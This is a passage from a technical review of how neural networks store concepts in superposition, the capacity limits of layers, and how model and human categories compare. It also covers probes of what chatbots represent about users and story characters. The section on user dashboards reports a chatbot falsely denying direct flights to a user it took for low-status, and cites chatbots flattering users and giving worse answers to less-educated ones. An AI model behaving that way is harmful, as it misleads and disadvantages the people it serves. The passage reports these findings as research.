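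A linear decoder can only multiply h by one constant and add another, and the best one for the dog feature is p + h/2. When p is 1 per cent, it gives 0.51 for a text that mentions only a dog, 0.01 for one that mentions neither, and −0.49 for one that mentions only a violin. It explains exactly half the variance however rare the features are, because a violin changes its output as much as a dog does. A linear probe can therefore recover a concept poorly even when the layer stores it almost perfectly.

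Sharing the activation also gives a lower average squared error than using it for one feature, as long as p is below one half. If the layer stored only the dog feature and always output zero for the violin, the error would be p, or 0.01. Sharing with the ReLU decoder reduces it to 2p², or 0.0002.

Some information is still permanently lost. Shi and colleagues also consider three features in a layer with two activations, where the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly, at any strength. But if all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, however much computation it uses.

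### How training divides the space

Networks find arrangements like these without anyone designing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer activations and then rebuild the list. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list x by a matrix W to get its activations, then computed

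x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the constants b can cancel small amounts of noise. Training minimised the squared difference between x′ and x, after multiplying each feature's error by a number called its importance. This number stands in for how much a feature would improve the predictions of a real network.

With five features and two activations, the network stored more features when they were zero more often. When they were never zero, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the other three. When they were zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions, like the dog and the violin, and left out the fifth. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

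Elhage and colleagues explain these results as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes, which is the error in reading one feature when others with overlapping directions are active. They also trained networks with two features but only one dimension to represent them in, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these settings, the second feature was left out, shared the dimension with the first, or took the whole dimension, with abrupt changes between these outcomes.

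We can measure the space each feature uses as a fraction of a dimension. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others uses one whole dimension, one in an opposite pair uses half, and one in a regular pentagon uses two fifths. These fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer.

A network can sometimes achieve a lower loss by ignoring a feature than by storing it. Suppose one feature is active in 5 per cent of inputs and has an importance of 1, while a second is active in 0.1 per cent and has an importance of 0.01. Ignoring the second adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, to the loss. If the two share an activation, the decoder gets both wrong whenever they occur together, which adds 0.05 × 0.001 × 1.01, or about 0.00005. Ignoring the second feature therefore adds about a fifth as much loss as sharing. If its importance were 1, ignoring it would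 add 0.001 and sharing only 0.0001, so it would be worth storing.

A network is also more likely to leave out a rare feature. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed to two opposite pairs, which left out the rare feature.

In these experiments, a concept's importance means its effect on the training error, which can be very different from its importance to people. Whether a patient understood the form she signed matters a great deal morally, but it may change very few of the words in a hospital's records. Representing it would do little to reduce the error of a network trained to predict those words. Even though the network could fit the concept, it may use the space for something that reduces the error more, such as the hospital's way of writing dates.

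*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that its toy models go from representing some features to representing all of them once they reach a critical width. This width rises with the average number of features active in an input. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far the behaviour of their own toy models carries over to real networks, and the same caution applies to this result.

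### Counting the directions

A layer of width m has room for far more than m directions if they only have to be nearly at right angles to one another. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is their dot product, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) showed that an exponentially large number of randomly chosen directions will almost certainly have small overlaps with one another.

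A short calculation gives a figure. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than e, in either sense, is at most about 2 exp(−me²/2). A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most N² exp(−me²/2). This is below one as long as N is less than

exp(me²/4)

and so at least one set of that size has no pair over the limit. For a layer of width 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions if the largest permitted overlap is 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if it is 0.2.

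These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true maximum may be much higher. For an overlap of 0.05 the formula gives only 13 directions, although the layer has 4,096 with no overlap at all. The guaranteed minimum also depends on the method of proof. Many papers cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the claim about near-right angles. The lemma shows that points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) applies it to a layer of width 768 with overlaps of up to one third and gets a guarantee of 13 directions, while the formula above gives about 1.8 billion. At an overlap of 0.1, the lemma guarantees more directions than dimensions only once the width reaches 29,748.

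Once features greatly outnumber dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more, where m is the number of dimensions. For a width of 4,096, that is 1/64. Even so, 6 × 10¹⁷ directions is far more than the number of concepts people could have, so a layer of ordinary width could hold every human concept if finding enough separate directions were the only problem.

### Reading many concepts at once

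The harder problem is reading those concepts when several are active together. A simple probe for "violin" takes the dot product of the activations with the violin direction. If a violin is present, it contributes 1 to the result. Every other active feature also contributes a little, in proportion to its overlap with the violin direction. If k other features each have an overlap of e, all with the same sign, the error is ke.

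The error has to stay below about 0.5 to tell whether a feature is present or absent. With 28,000 directions in a layer of width 4,096 and overlaps of up to 0.1, five other active features could be enough to reach that limit. Allowing for ten would mean halving the maximum overlap to 0.05, which requires a width of 16,384 for 28,000 directions by the formula above. Allowing for twenty would require a width of 65,536, because the width has to quadruple each time the number of active features doubles.

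Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k features are active. They prove that for N possible features, a width on the order of k² log N is enough, and a width of at least (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary, up to a constant factor. These bounds are close, so a linear decoder cannot do much better than k² log N. The required width therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but roughly quadratically with the number active at once.

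Their lower bound also covers networks that use one direction to write a feature into the activations and another to read it. The reading direction of each feature has to be close to a right angle to the writing directions of the others. For example, "cat" and "happy" could have similar writing directions, and a probe for "cat" would still work perfectly if it were at right angles to the writing direction of "happy". So similar directions for two concepts do not show that the network confuses them.

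A decoder that can search needs much less width. Sparse optimisation searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activations. Garg and colleagues cite classical results showing that a width on the order of k log(N/k) is enough for exact recovery. These results come from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With a million possible features, going from 10 active features to 20 multiplies this width by about 1.9, compared with 4 for the linear method.

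The next layer of a network doesn't run a search like this. It multiplies the activations by its weights, adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and such a function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features it can read. ReLU's success on the dog and the violin is consistent with this, because the theorem requires success on every combination and that decoder failed when both were present. A researcher with a search algorithm may therefore be able to fully recover a concept from a layer's activations even when it is very hard for the network itself to read in one step.

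Success on every combination is a demanding requirement. On most inputs, the errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size of the interference as √(k/m), where k is the number of active features and m is the layer's width. In a layer of width 4,096, this is 0.05 with 10 active features, 0.16 with 100 and 0.5 with 1,000.

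They then calculate the width needed to read pairs of features. In their model, the features are yes-or-no, their directions are random, and every set of k active features is equally likely. Each pair has its own unit, which should switch on only if both features are active. A standard for accuracy could require either the expected number of wrong units or the probability of any wrong unit to shrink to zero. The first requirement is stricter because all the units read the same activations and so tend to fail together. If one input in 1,000 makes 5,000 units wrong, the average is five errors per input, although 99.9 per cent of inputs have none.

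With 10 active features out of a million, their formulas give widths between about 1,400 and 2,600, depending on the standard and on how each unit's threshold is set. With 100, they give widths between 20,600 and 29,500. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit of very large numbers. Still, multiplying the number of active features by 10 multiplies the width by 11 to 15 here, whereas a rule based on the square of that number (k²) would multiply it by 100.

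A layer can be wide enough to detect "consent" correctly on almost every ordinary input, yet too narrow to prevent some rare combination of other features from triggering a false detection. This gap between typical and worst-case inputs matters for robustness because a powerful optimiser may find such a combination.

A layer's activations can also carry only a limited amount of information at one time. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) found that a sum of random vectors storing a sequence of items carries about half a bit per neuron. At that rate, a layer of 4,096 neurons would carry about 2,000 bits. Specifying which 10 of 6 × 10¹⁷ features are active takes about 570 bits, which fits easily, but specifying 100 takes about 5,400 bits, more than the layer can carry.

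### Storing a concept and computing it

Before a layer can store a concept, an earlier part of the network has to compute it. For example, a network might represent "signed under threat" by combining a feature for signing with a feature for a threat. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features requires a much larger network than storing them.

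Adler and Shavit study networks that check many pairs of features at once. The inputs are yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active, and each output indicates whether both features in a particular pair are active. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. Adler and Shavit assume that a single network design has to handle any list of pairs, with only the weights changing between lists.

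The lower bound on network size comes from counting the possible lists of pairs to compute. A list of 1,000 pairs can be arranged in 1,000! different orders, and the weights need about 8,530 bits to specify the right one. In general, N outputs need on the order of N log N bits. A layer of width m has about m² weights, each holding a limited number of bits, so a network with a small, fixed number of layers can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features.

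For a layer of width m = 4,096, using logarithms to base 2, m²/log m is about 1.4 million. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower. Either way, it is far smaller than the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions available in that layer. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes.

Some constructed networks come close to this limit. They make no errors when few enough inputs are active, which lets many stages follow one another without errors building up. With k active inputs, the resources they need increase by a factor that grows as k2ᵏ, which is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten. Nobody has shown that every construction needs this increase, since the lower bound is for two active inputs.

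Shi and colleagues point out that Adler and Shavit's bound does not apply to a network built for one particular function. Computing all possible pairs in a standard order is a single function, and other researchers have designed narrower networks that do it. Regular patterns take few weights to compute, and the bound is about lists that follow no pattern.

If each human concept were a simple combination of features that the system already computes, the model would have room to list every combination, even if the list followed no pattern. Choosing one pair out of a million features takes about 39 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter a model with 8 billion parameters could store more than 700 million such choices. But concepts like "appealing" are unlikely to be that simple. If the rule for one of them combines thousands of features in a way that follows no short pattern, the result still takes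 only one direction to store, but the model needs enough bits to hold the whole rule in order to compute it, so the length of the rule matters more than the width of the layer.

### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a network with 50 neurons, whose task is to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that the network made smaller errors than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. This suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task, as set up, also mixed the features slightly. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

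Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network of the same size without the mixing. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When it minimised a higher power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all 100 about equally well. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The outputs were on average about a fifth too small. The network had the same capacity in both cases, so the way training measured error determined whether it dropped half the features.

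Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared 40 published sets of feature directions with random directions. Most of the sets came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The number of features and the width determine the minimum average interference that a linear decoder can achieve. Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of this minimum. All 40 published sets were further from it, by 0.6 to 20 per cent.

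The difference from random directions is modest on average but larger in the worst case. When enough features are active at once, at least one of them can no longer be read reliably by any linear rule. The published sets all reached that point sooner than random directions did, by between 4 and 40 active features. Almost all the excess interference disappeared when the autoencoders came from a copy of a model with random weights, so Borobia and colleagues conclude that it reflects what the model learned. The learned directions are spread unevenly, so some features are more crowded than others, and the one that matters could be read poorly even if the average over all features is good.

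Evidence about whole language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues cite a toy model by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which error falls in proportion to 1/m when all features share the available space. In real language models, Liu and colleagues found that error falls roughly as 1/m^0.91. Heavy reliance on superposition would explain this result, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

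Probes can also find computed features that did not come from training. Shi and colleagues report a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable random networks contain readable answers for every pair of inputs before any training.

### Concepts that are common, graded or correlated

Most of these results assume that features are rare and independent, and many also assume that each feature is either present or absent. Many human concepts are common, correlated with other concepts, and present to varying degrees.

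Some concepts, such as "wants", are active nearly all the time, because most text involves a person who wants something. A common concept is hard to fit into shared dimensions because it interferes with its neighbours on almost every input. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it, leaving it more space. A concept that is almost always active may need close to a whole dimension. A layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for many such concepts, but not exponentially many.

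Other concepts come in degrees, such as how severe a pain is or how willingly someone agrees to something. Telling whether a feature is present requires an error below 0.5, while placing it on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 requires an error below 0.05. The width that Garg and colleagues' method needs grows as one over the square of the permitted error, so placing a feature on that scale takes a hundred times the width. Some concepts may not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, and a count of separate directions doesn't apply to those.

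Correlations between concepts can let a network save space or cause it to lose information. Concepts that never occur together can share a dimension with almost no loss of information, as "dog" and "violin" could if no text ever mentioned both. Concepts that usually occur together are more of a problem. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair were always active together but with different values. When the features were rare, the networks represented all six separately. As the features became more common, the networks merged one pair after another into a single direction, which represented the sum of the two features but not the difference between them.

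People who go along with something have usually agreed to it, so a network that is short of space could store "agrees" and "goes along with it" as one feature and lose very little accuracy on ordinary text. This feature would represent "agrees" faithfully in familiar cases, but it would also be active for someone who goes along with a robbery at gunpoint without agreeing to it. A wider layer would have room to keep the two concepts separate, but training would favor separating them only if the data contained enough cases in which they differ.

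## Whether models compress concepts as people do

A network that stores "agrees" and "goes along with it" as one feature saves space by losing the difference between them. People's concepts lose details too. The concept "dog", for example, covers both chihuahuas and wolfhounds. If models and people lose roughly the same details, translating between their concepts should be fairly easy. If they lose different ones, a model may not keep distinctions that people care about, either because it has no room for them or because its training didn't reward keeping them.

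### Bits spent and detail lost

Suppose a vet has eight patients: rabbits weighing 2 and 4 kilograms, cats weighing 4 and 6, spaniels weighing 14 and 16, and collies weighing 18 and 20. Each is equally likely to be next. A receptionist calls out the next patient's category, and the vet guesses that the patient weighs the average for that category. With more categories, each announcement takes more bits, but the vet's guesses are closer.

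| Categories | Bits | Average squared error in weight |
|---|---|---|
| One category for all | 0 | 45.75 |
| Dog, other | 1 | 3.5 |
| Rabbit, cat, spaniel, collie | 2 | 1 |
| A name for each patient | 3 | 0 |

The first bit removes most of the error, and each further bit removes less. The rate-distortion trade-off is between the number of bits in a description and the error it leaves. The best choice minimises R + λD, where R is the number of bits, D is the average error and λ is the weight given to error. If λ is 0.1, the sum is 1.35 for two categories and 2.1 for four, so two are better. If λ is 0.5, the sum is 2.75 for two and 2.5 for four, so four are better.

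The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, replaces the error with information about something the user wants to know. Suppose the rabbits and spaniels are nervous, the cats and collies are calm, and the vet only wants to know which patients are nervous. "Dog" and "other" are now useless, because half of each group is nervous. "Nervous" and "calm" also take one bit and answer the question completely. The method minimises

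I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

where X is the patient, Z is the category and Y is the temperament. I(X;Z) is the number of bits the category gives about the patient, I(Z;Y) is the number it gives about temperament, and β is the value of a bit about temperament.

Sorting by temperament does very poorly when scored on weight. The average squared error is 43.5, hardly better than having no categories. Whether a set of categories compresses well therefore depends on which errors matter.

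### Categories in embeddings

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how people and language models trade compression against meaning. In the 2026 revision, which covers more than 40 models, they conclude that models compress aggressively and lose nuances that people keep.

The human data come from three psychology studies published between 1973 and 1978. Participants rated how well items fitted a category. A robin, for example, scored as a more typical bird than a bat. The combined set has 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing. These are mostly concrete nouns, which are much easier cases than "consent" or "appealing".

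To study the models, Shani and colleagues used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They took some from the input layer, where context has no effect, and others from later layers after the model had read a sentence such as "This is a robin." Most of the models were decoders, which generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Others were encoders such as BERT, which represent a text without continuing it. The researchers also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed embedding.

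The k-means algorithm then sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the best layer of each model scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The result for the input layer is less clear, because the paper's text gives an average of about 0.45 but its detailed table has no score above 0.29. The table also includes negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so some columns may be in the wrong order.

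Agreement was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. At the input layer, BERT-large's correlations with the ratings were between 0.25 and 0.38 across the three studies, while most decoders scored below 0.15. The layers whose clusters best matched human categories often did worse on typicality. In BERT-large, the correlation on the smallest dataset fell from 0.38 at the input layer to −0.12 at the best-matching layer.

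To find out who compresses more efficiently, they scored each set of categories with

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

where X is the item, C is its category and the distortion is the average squared distance between an embedding and the centre of its cluster. A lower score is better. This is the same calculation as the vet's, with distances between embeddings in place of differences in weight. With β set to 1, clusters from the models scored lower than human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept this apparent inefficiency because richer concepts help them to reason flexibly.

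They didn't test that explanation directly, but they did compare L with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for 13 models. They found no significant correlation, so a low L is a poor guide to how capable a model is. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest L, 1.32, and Gemma 2 9B had the highest, 2.47, but their exam scores were similar, at 68 and 72 per cent.

### Whether clusters are a fair measure

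The comparison of L scores favours the models, because k-means searches for clusters with low distortion, which is one of the two terms in L. People didn't choose their categories to minimise distances between a model's embeddings, so human categories would probably score worse even if the model represented every one of them perfectly.

A lower L also doesn't mean that models use fewer bits. The vet's two ways of sorting into two categories both use one bit, but with β set to 1, sorting into dogs and others gives an L of 4.5, while sorting by temperament gives 44.5. L depends on the scale of the embeddings too. Doubling every number in them would quadruple the distortion without changing what they represent, so setting β to 1 has no special meaning.

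Clustering also groups words by whatever varies most in their embeddings, which may not be the concept in question. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, one for how common the word is and one for whether it names a bird. "Duck" is (10, 1), "dog" is (10, 0), "hoopoe" is (0, 1) and "okapi" is (0, 0). Splitting these words into two clusters puts "duck" with "dog" and "hoopoe" with "okapi". Each cluster then contains one bird and one non-bird, even though a linear probe could identify the birds without error from the second number.

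The typicality test has a similar weakness. People rated how well an item fitted a category, while the models read a sentence that mentioned neither the category nor typicality. A model might rate a penguin as an unusual bird when asked, even if its embeddings of "penguin" and "bird" are no further apart than those of "robin" and "bird". Weak correlations between embedding similarity and human ratings show that this measure doesn't follow human judgement, but they are much weaker evidence that the model lacks information about typicality.

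### Human languages and colour

Research on colour naming reaches almost the opposite conclusion about people. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and similar data for American English. They treated each language as a code. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and the listener works out which colours the speaker might mean.

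A code's complexity is the number of bits the word carries about what the speaker has in mind. If speakers mention all the chips equally often, six equal categories take about 2.6 bits, while a separate name for every chip takes 8.4. A code's accuracy is the number of bits the word gives about the actual colour. To calculate it, Zaslavsky and colleagues placed the chips in a standard model of human colour vision, in which distances between nearby colours roughly match how different they look. They represented each chip as a small blur because people can't perfectly distinguish neighbouring colours.

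For each level of complexity, the information bottleneck gives the highest accuracy any code could achieve. All the languages came close to this limit. To check that the limit wasn't easy to approach, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting its categories around the colour circle. 93 per cent of the real languages made a better trade-off than any of their variants.

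The calculation also requires an estimate of how often speakers need to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived this estimate from the naming data, which could have made the languages look more efficient than they are. They therefore tested the model on languages left out of the estimate. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) reports that these languages fell short of the limit by 0.18 on average. An earlier theory, which measured complexity by the number of common colour terms, left an average gap of 0.70 from its own optimum.

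Other kinds of words show similar patterns. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) finds that Dutch and French names for containers are also close to the limit, even though the categories overlap and speakers often disagree about which name to use. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications of the same method to grammatical person, tense and words such as "this" and "that".

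These results are compatible with those of Shani and colleagues because the two studies measure different errors. The colour study measures how much a human listener learns from a word, using distances based on human vision, while Shani and colleagues measure distances between a model's embeddings. Human categories can therefore be efficient by the first measure and inefficient by the second.

Efficient languages differ because each level of complexity has its own best code. One language might use a single word for green and blue where another uses two. Both can be efficient, but a listener can't tell from the single word which color is meant. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the finer concept isn't a function of the coarser one. A model could therefore compress as efficiently as people do and still lack a distinction they make.

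### Language models naming colours

*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested 39 language models on the colour-naming task. Each model received a chip's red, green and blue values and chose one of 14 English colour terms. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English system, but no model matched it exactly. Many models made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Some models' naming systems looked more like those of other languages. For example, Olmo 2 32B's categories resembled those of Mayoruna.

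The form of the input made a large difference. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the test on the four best models with coordinates from the model of human colour vision, which match human perception more closely, and all four did worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the models represent colour differently from people. The models may also have done worse because they had seen far less text that pairs colour names with these coordinates than with red, green and blue values, which are common on web pages.

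Models that name colours well might be copying patterns in English text, so Imel and Zaslavsky also ran an experiment with invented words. They gave a model lists of numbers with randomly assigned labels such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", without saying that the numbers represented colours. The model then labelled all 330 colour chips, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, for up to 13 rounds. Because each round provides only six examples per word, the model has to guess the rest, and its own tendencies gradually shape the categories. In an earlier, similar experiment with people, random categories came to resemble those of real languages.

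All four large models in this experiment moved towards the efficient limit, usually within about four rounds. Gemini's final systems covered roughly the same range of complexity as human languages, while those of Gemma, Qwen and Llama ended at the simpler end of the range. With 14 invented words, Gemini also matched human languages better than a simple program that gives each chip the label of the nearest example. The other three models matched them less well than this program did. Gemini's result is therefore good evidence that it tends to form categories in a human-like way, but the evidence for the other models is weaker.

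### Comparing the dimensions of concepts

Researchers can also compare the dimensions along which concepts vary. People's judgements about which objects are similar yield dimensions such as "food", "furniture" and "long and thin". In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to represent concepts with only 20 numbers and tested whether the results resembled human dimensions.

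The networks learned from images rather than text. One part of the network uses a concept's 20 numbers to adjust another part, which then classifies whether an image shows that concept. Training adjusts both the network and the numbers. On new images from 1,000 categories, accuracy ranged from 86 to 100 per cent by category, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Guo and colleagues compared the networks' concepts with human ones by calculating the distance between every pair of 332 concepts in each system and correlating the distances. When they averaged over 30 networks, the correlation was 0.29 with a set of 49 dimensions derived from people's similarity judgements. It was 0.14 with a second set, of 65 dimensions based on neurobiology, which includes spatial, temporal and emotional features as well as visual ones. The correlations for individual networks were lower, averaging about 0.07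 and 0.04 respectively. A network can therefore separate 1,000 categories well without organising them much like people do.

Despite these weak correlations, the networks could make some use of human dimensions. In a test with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues supplied concept numbers based on human similarity judgements and left one category out of training at a time. Given only the human-derived numbers for the missing category, a network recognised it with 70 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 75 per cent for numbers derived from Word2Vec. The researchers also trained a small translator between the concepts of two networks, one of which had never learned a certain category. After translation, that network recognised the category with 73 per cent accuracy. These results are well above chance but fall far short of faithful translation.

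In a test that bears directly on capacity, they replaced the learned concept numbers with random ones that stayed fixed during training. A network with three layers in each of its two parts still reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, but one with a single layer in each part reached only 79.3 per cent. The smaller network reached 95.4 per cent when it could learn its own concept numbers. A larger network can work around arbitrary concepts, so it benefits much less than a smaller one from concepts suited to its task. This supports Wentworth's view that limited capacity encourages useful abstractions, although the abstractions that suit a task need not be the ones people use.

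### Shortage of capacity or a different objective

A lack of storage capacity can't explain why large models fail to reproduce English colour names. A table that assigns one of 14 terms to each of 330 colour chips takes about 1,260 bits, which would fit in about 350 parameters at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. Yet Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did not closely match English colour naming. A model also has to interpret the colour coordinates, but 70 billion parameters should leave plenty of room for that.

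Training has a clearer effect. Imel and Zaslavsky tracked Olmo 2 32B during training and found that its agreement with English rose only slightly in the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Agreement then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of the second stage, which used a curated dataset that included examples of instructions and answers. The model had the same number of parameters throughout. The new data may have taught it colour categories or made it better at answering questions about categories it already had, but in either case the problem was not a lack of capacity.

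The typicality results also suggest that a shortage of storage doesn't explain why models differ from people. Shani and colleagues tested several models, including the text encoder of CLIP, which learned to match captions with images. It has about 63 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 70B. At the input layer, its correlations with human typicality ratings were between 0.29 and 0.53, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for Llama. CLIP and Llama differ in design, training data and objective, so it's unclear from this comparison which matters most. When Shani and colleagues compared encoders and decoders from families with matched training data, the encoders still agreed better with human categories.

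The way systems communicate can also shape their categories. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to play a game in which they had to tell colours apart. The networks developed naming systems that balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. This balance depended on the networks using separate symbols, as people use words, rather than continuous signals. Human biology is therefore not necessary for human-like efficiency, at least for colours. A language model's internal activations are continuous, so they are not under the same pressure to form a small set of distinct categories.

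Capacity seems to matter more when a model has to learn categories from examples in its prompt. With 14 invented words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and most of the large models could not reliably repeat the labels they had just seen. Imel and Zaslavsky also ran 20 series of rounds with four smaller models, each allowed between two and six words. In 19 of the series, the model ended up using the same word for every colour. These models could easily store a few colour categories in their weights, so the likely limit is how much they can work out from a prompt at once. The small models may also have had less suitable training, so size alone may not explain the failures.

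Most of the differences from human concepts in these studies therefore seem to come from training, with limits on computation adding to them in some tasks. Extra capacity could still help a system whose objective differs from people's. If the receptionist cares only about weight and can send one bit, the best categories are "dog" and "other", which don't help the vet predict temperament. With two bits, the receptionist can say "rabbit", "cat", "spaniel" or "collie", and the vet can work out which patients are nervous, even though the categories weren't chosen for that purpose. This works only because temperament can be predicted from the finer categories. If each of the four categories contained one nervous animal and one calm one, the second bit would improve the guesses about weight but not about temperament.

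## What models represent about people

Colours and animals are easy cases for shared concepts, because a system can learn about them without learning much about minds. The argument that prediction leads to human concepts is mainly about predicting people, whose behaviour depends on what they believe, feel and want. Some researchers have tested this argument by looking inside a model for variables that represent beliefs, feelings and desires, then altering them to see what changes. Others have compared a model's predictions with what people did.

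### A model's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot released by Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of each kind. They added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to the end of each conversation and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last word.

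Each category, such as "adolescent", has its own probe and so needs one direction in a layer of width 5,120. All four attributes need only 12 directions. The best probes correctly classified about 94 to 98 per cent of the invented conversations held back for testing.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by pushing its activations along these directions while it answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 then compared answers given under opposite settings, such as male and female, and tried to match each answer to its setting. It succeeded for 80 to 93 per cent of the questions. A second set of directions, trained on activations at the end of the user's last message, raised this to between 93 and 100 per cent but was slightly worse for reading the attributes. The best direction for reading a concept may therefore not be the best one for controlling the model's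 behaviour.

Some of the effects were subtle. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The probes were less accurate with real people. In a study with 19 volunteers, they matched the users' reports of age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, they were right about 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. The group was small and highly educated, so these figures are rough. The probes were also trained on invented users, so they may detect how a language model portrays women's writing, which could be inaccurate.

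The chatbot suggested dresses to one man while the probe showed him as female. The probe was wrong about his gender, but it correctly showed what was influencing the chatbot's answers. A model can therefore use an inaccurate representation of its user.

A model with a more accurate picture of its user isn't always safer. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots tell people what they probably want to hear and may give worse answers to those who seem less educated. A human simulator would also need an accurate picture of the user.

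### What a character believes

A person can believe something false, so a system that predicts people needs to keep their beliefs separate from the facts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how models do this in very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other does. If asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown".

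Prakash and colleagues, working mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, found that the model marks each character, container and drink in a story as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", its activations also hold copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model brings their marks to the end of the question and matches them with the copies at "beer". This retrieves the mark for "first drink", which the model uses in a second lookup to fetch the word "beer". The researchers call each of these lookups a lookback.

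They tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. In the story that received the activations, the first drink was "beer" and the second was "coffee", which was the answer. In the source story, the answer was the first drink, "tea". Copying the activations at the end of the prompt after layer 56 changed the receiving story's answer to "tea", as one would expect if those layers hold the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", so these layers seem to carry the mark for "first drink" instead of the word.

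The swap also worked when the researchers copied only part of the activations. They searched for this part among at most 500 directions and describe it as low-rank, meaning it has few dimensions.

If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback connects him to her actions. Replacing the activations that encode this relation changes the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink that Bob would have seen. Prakash and colleagues aren't certain what information this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two characters don't distinguish the possibilities.

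This method saves capacity because the model doesn't need a separate list of beliefs for every character. It can store each event once, with marks for the people and things involved, and work out an answer when asked. Each word in the text also has its own set of activations, so a long story provides far more room than the width of a single layer. But a probe for Bob's belief may find nothing if it is used before anyone asks about that belief.

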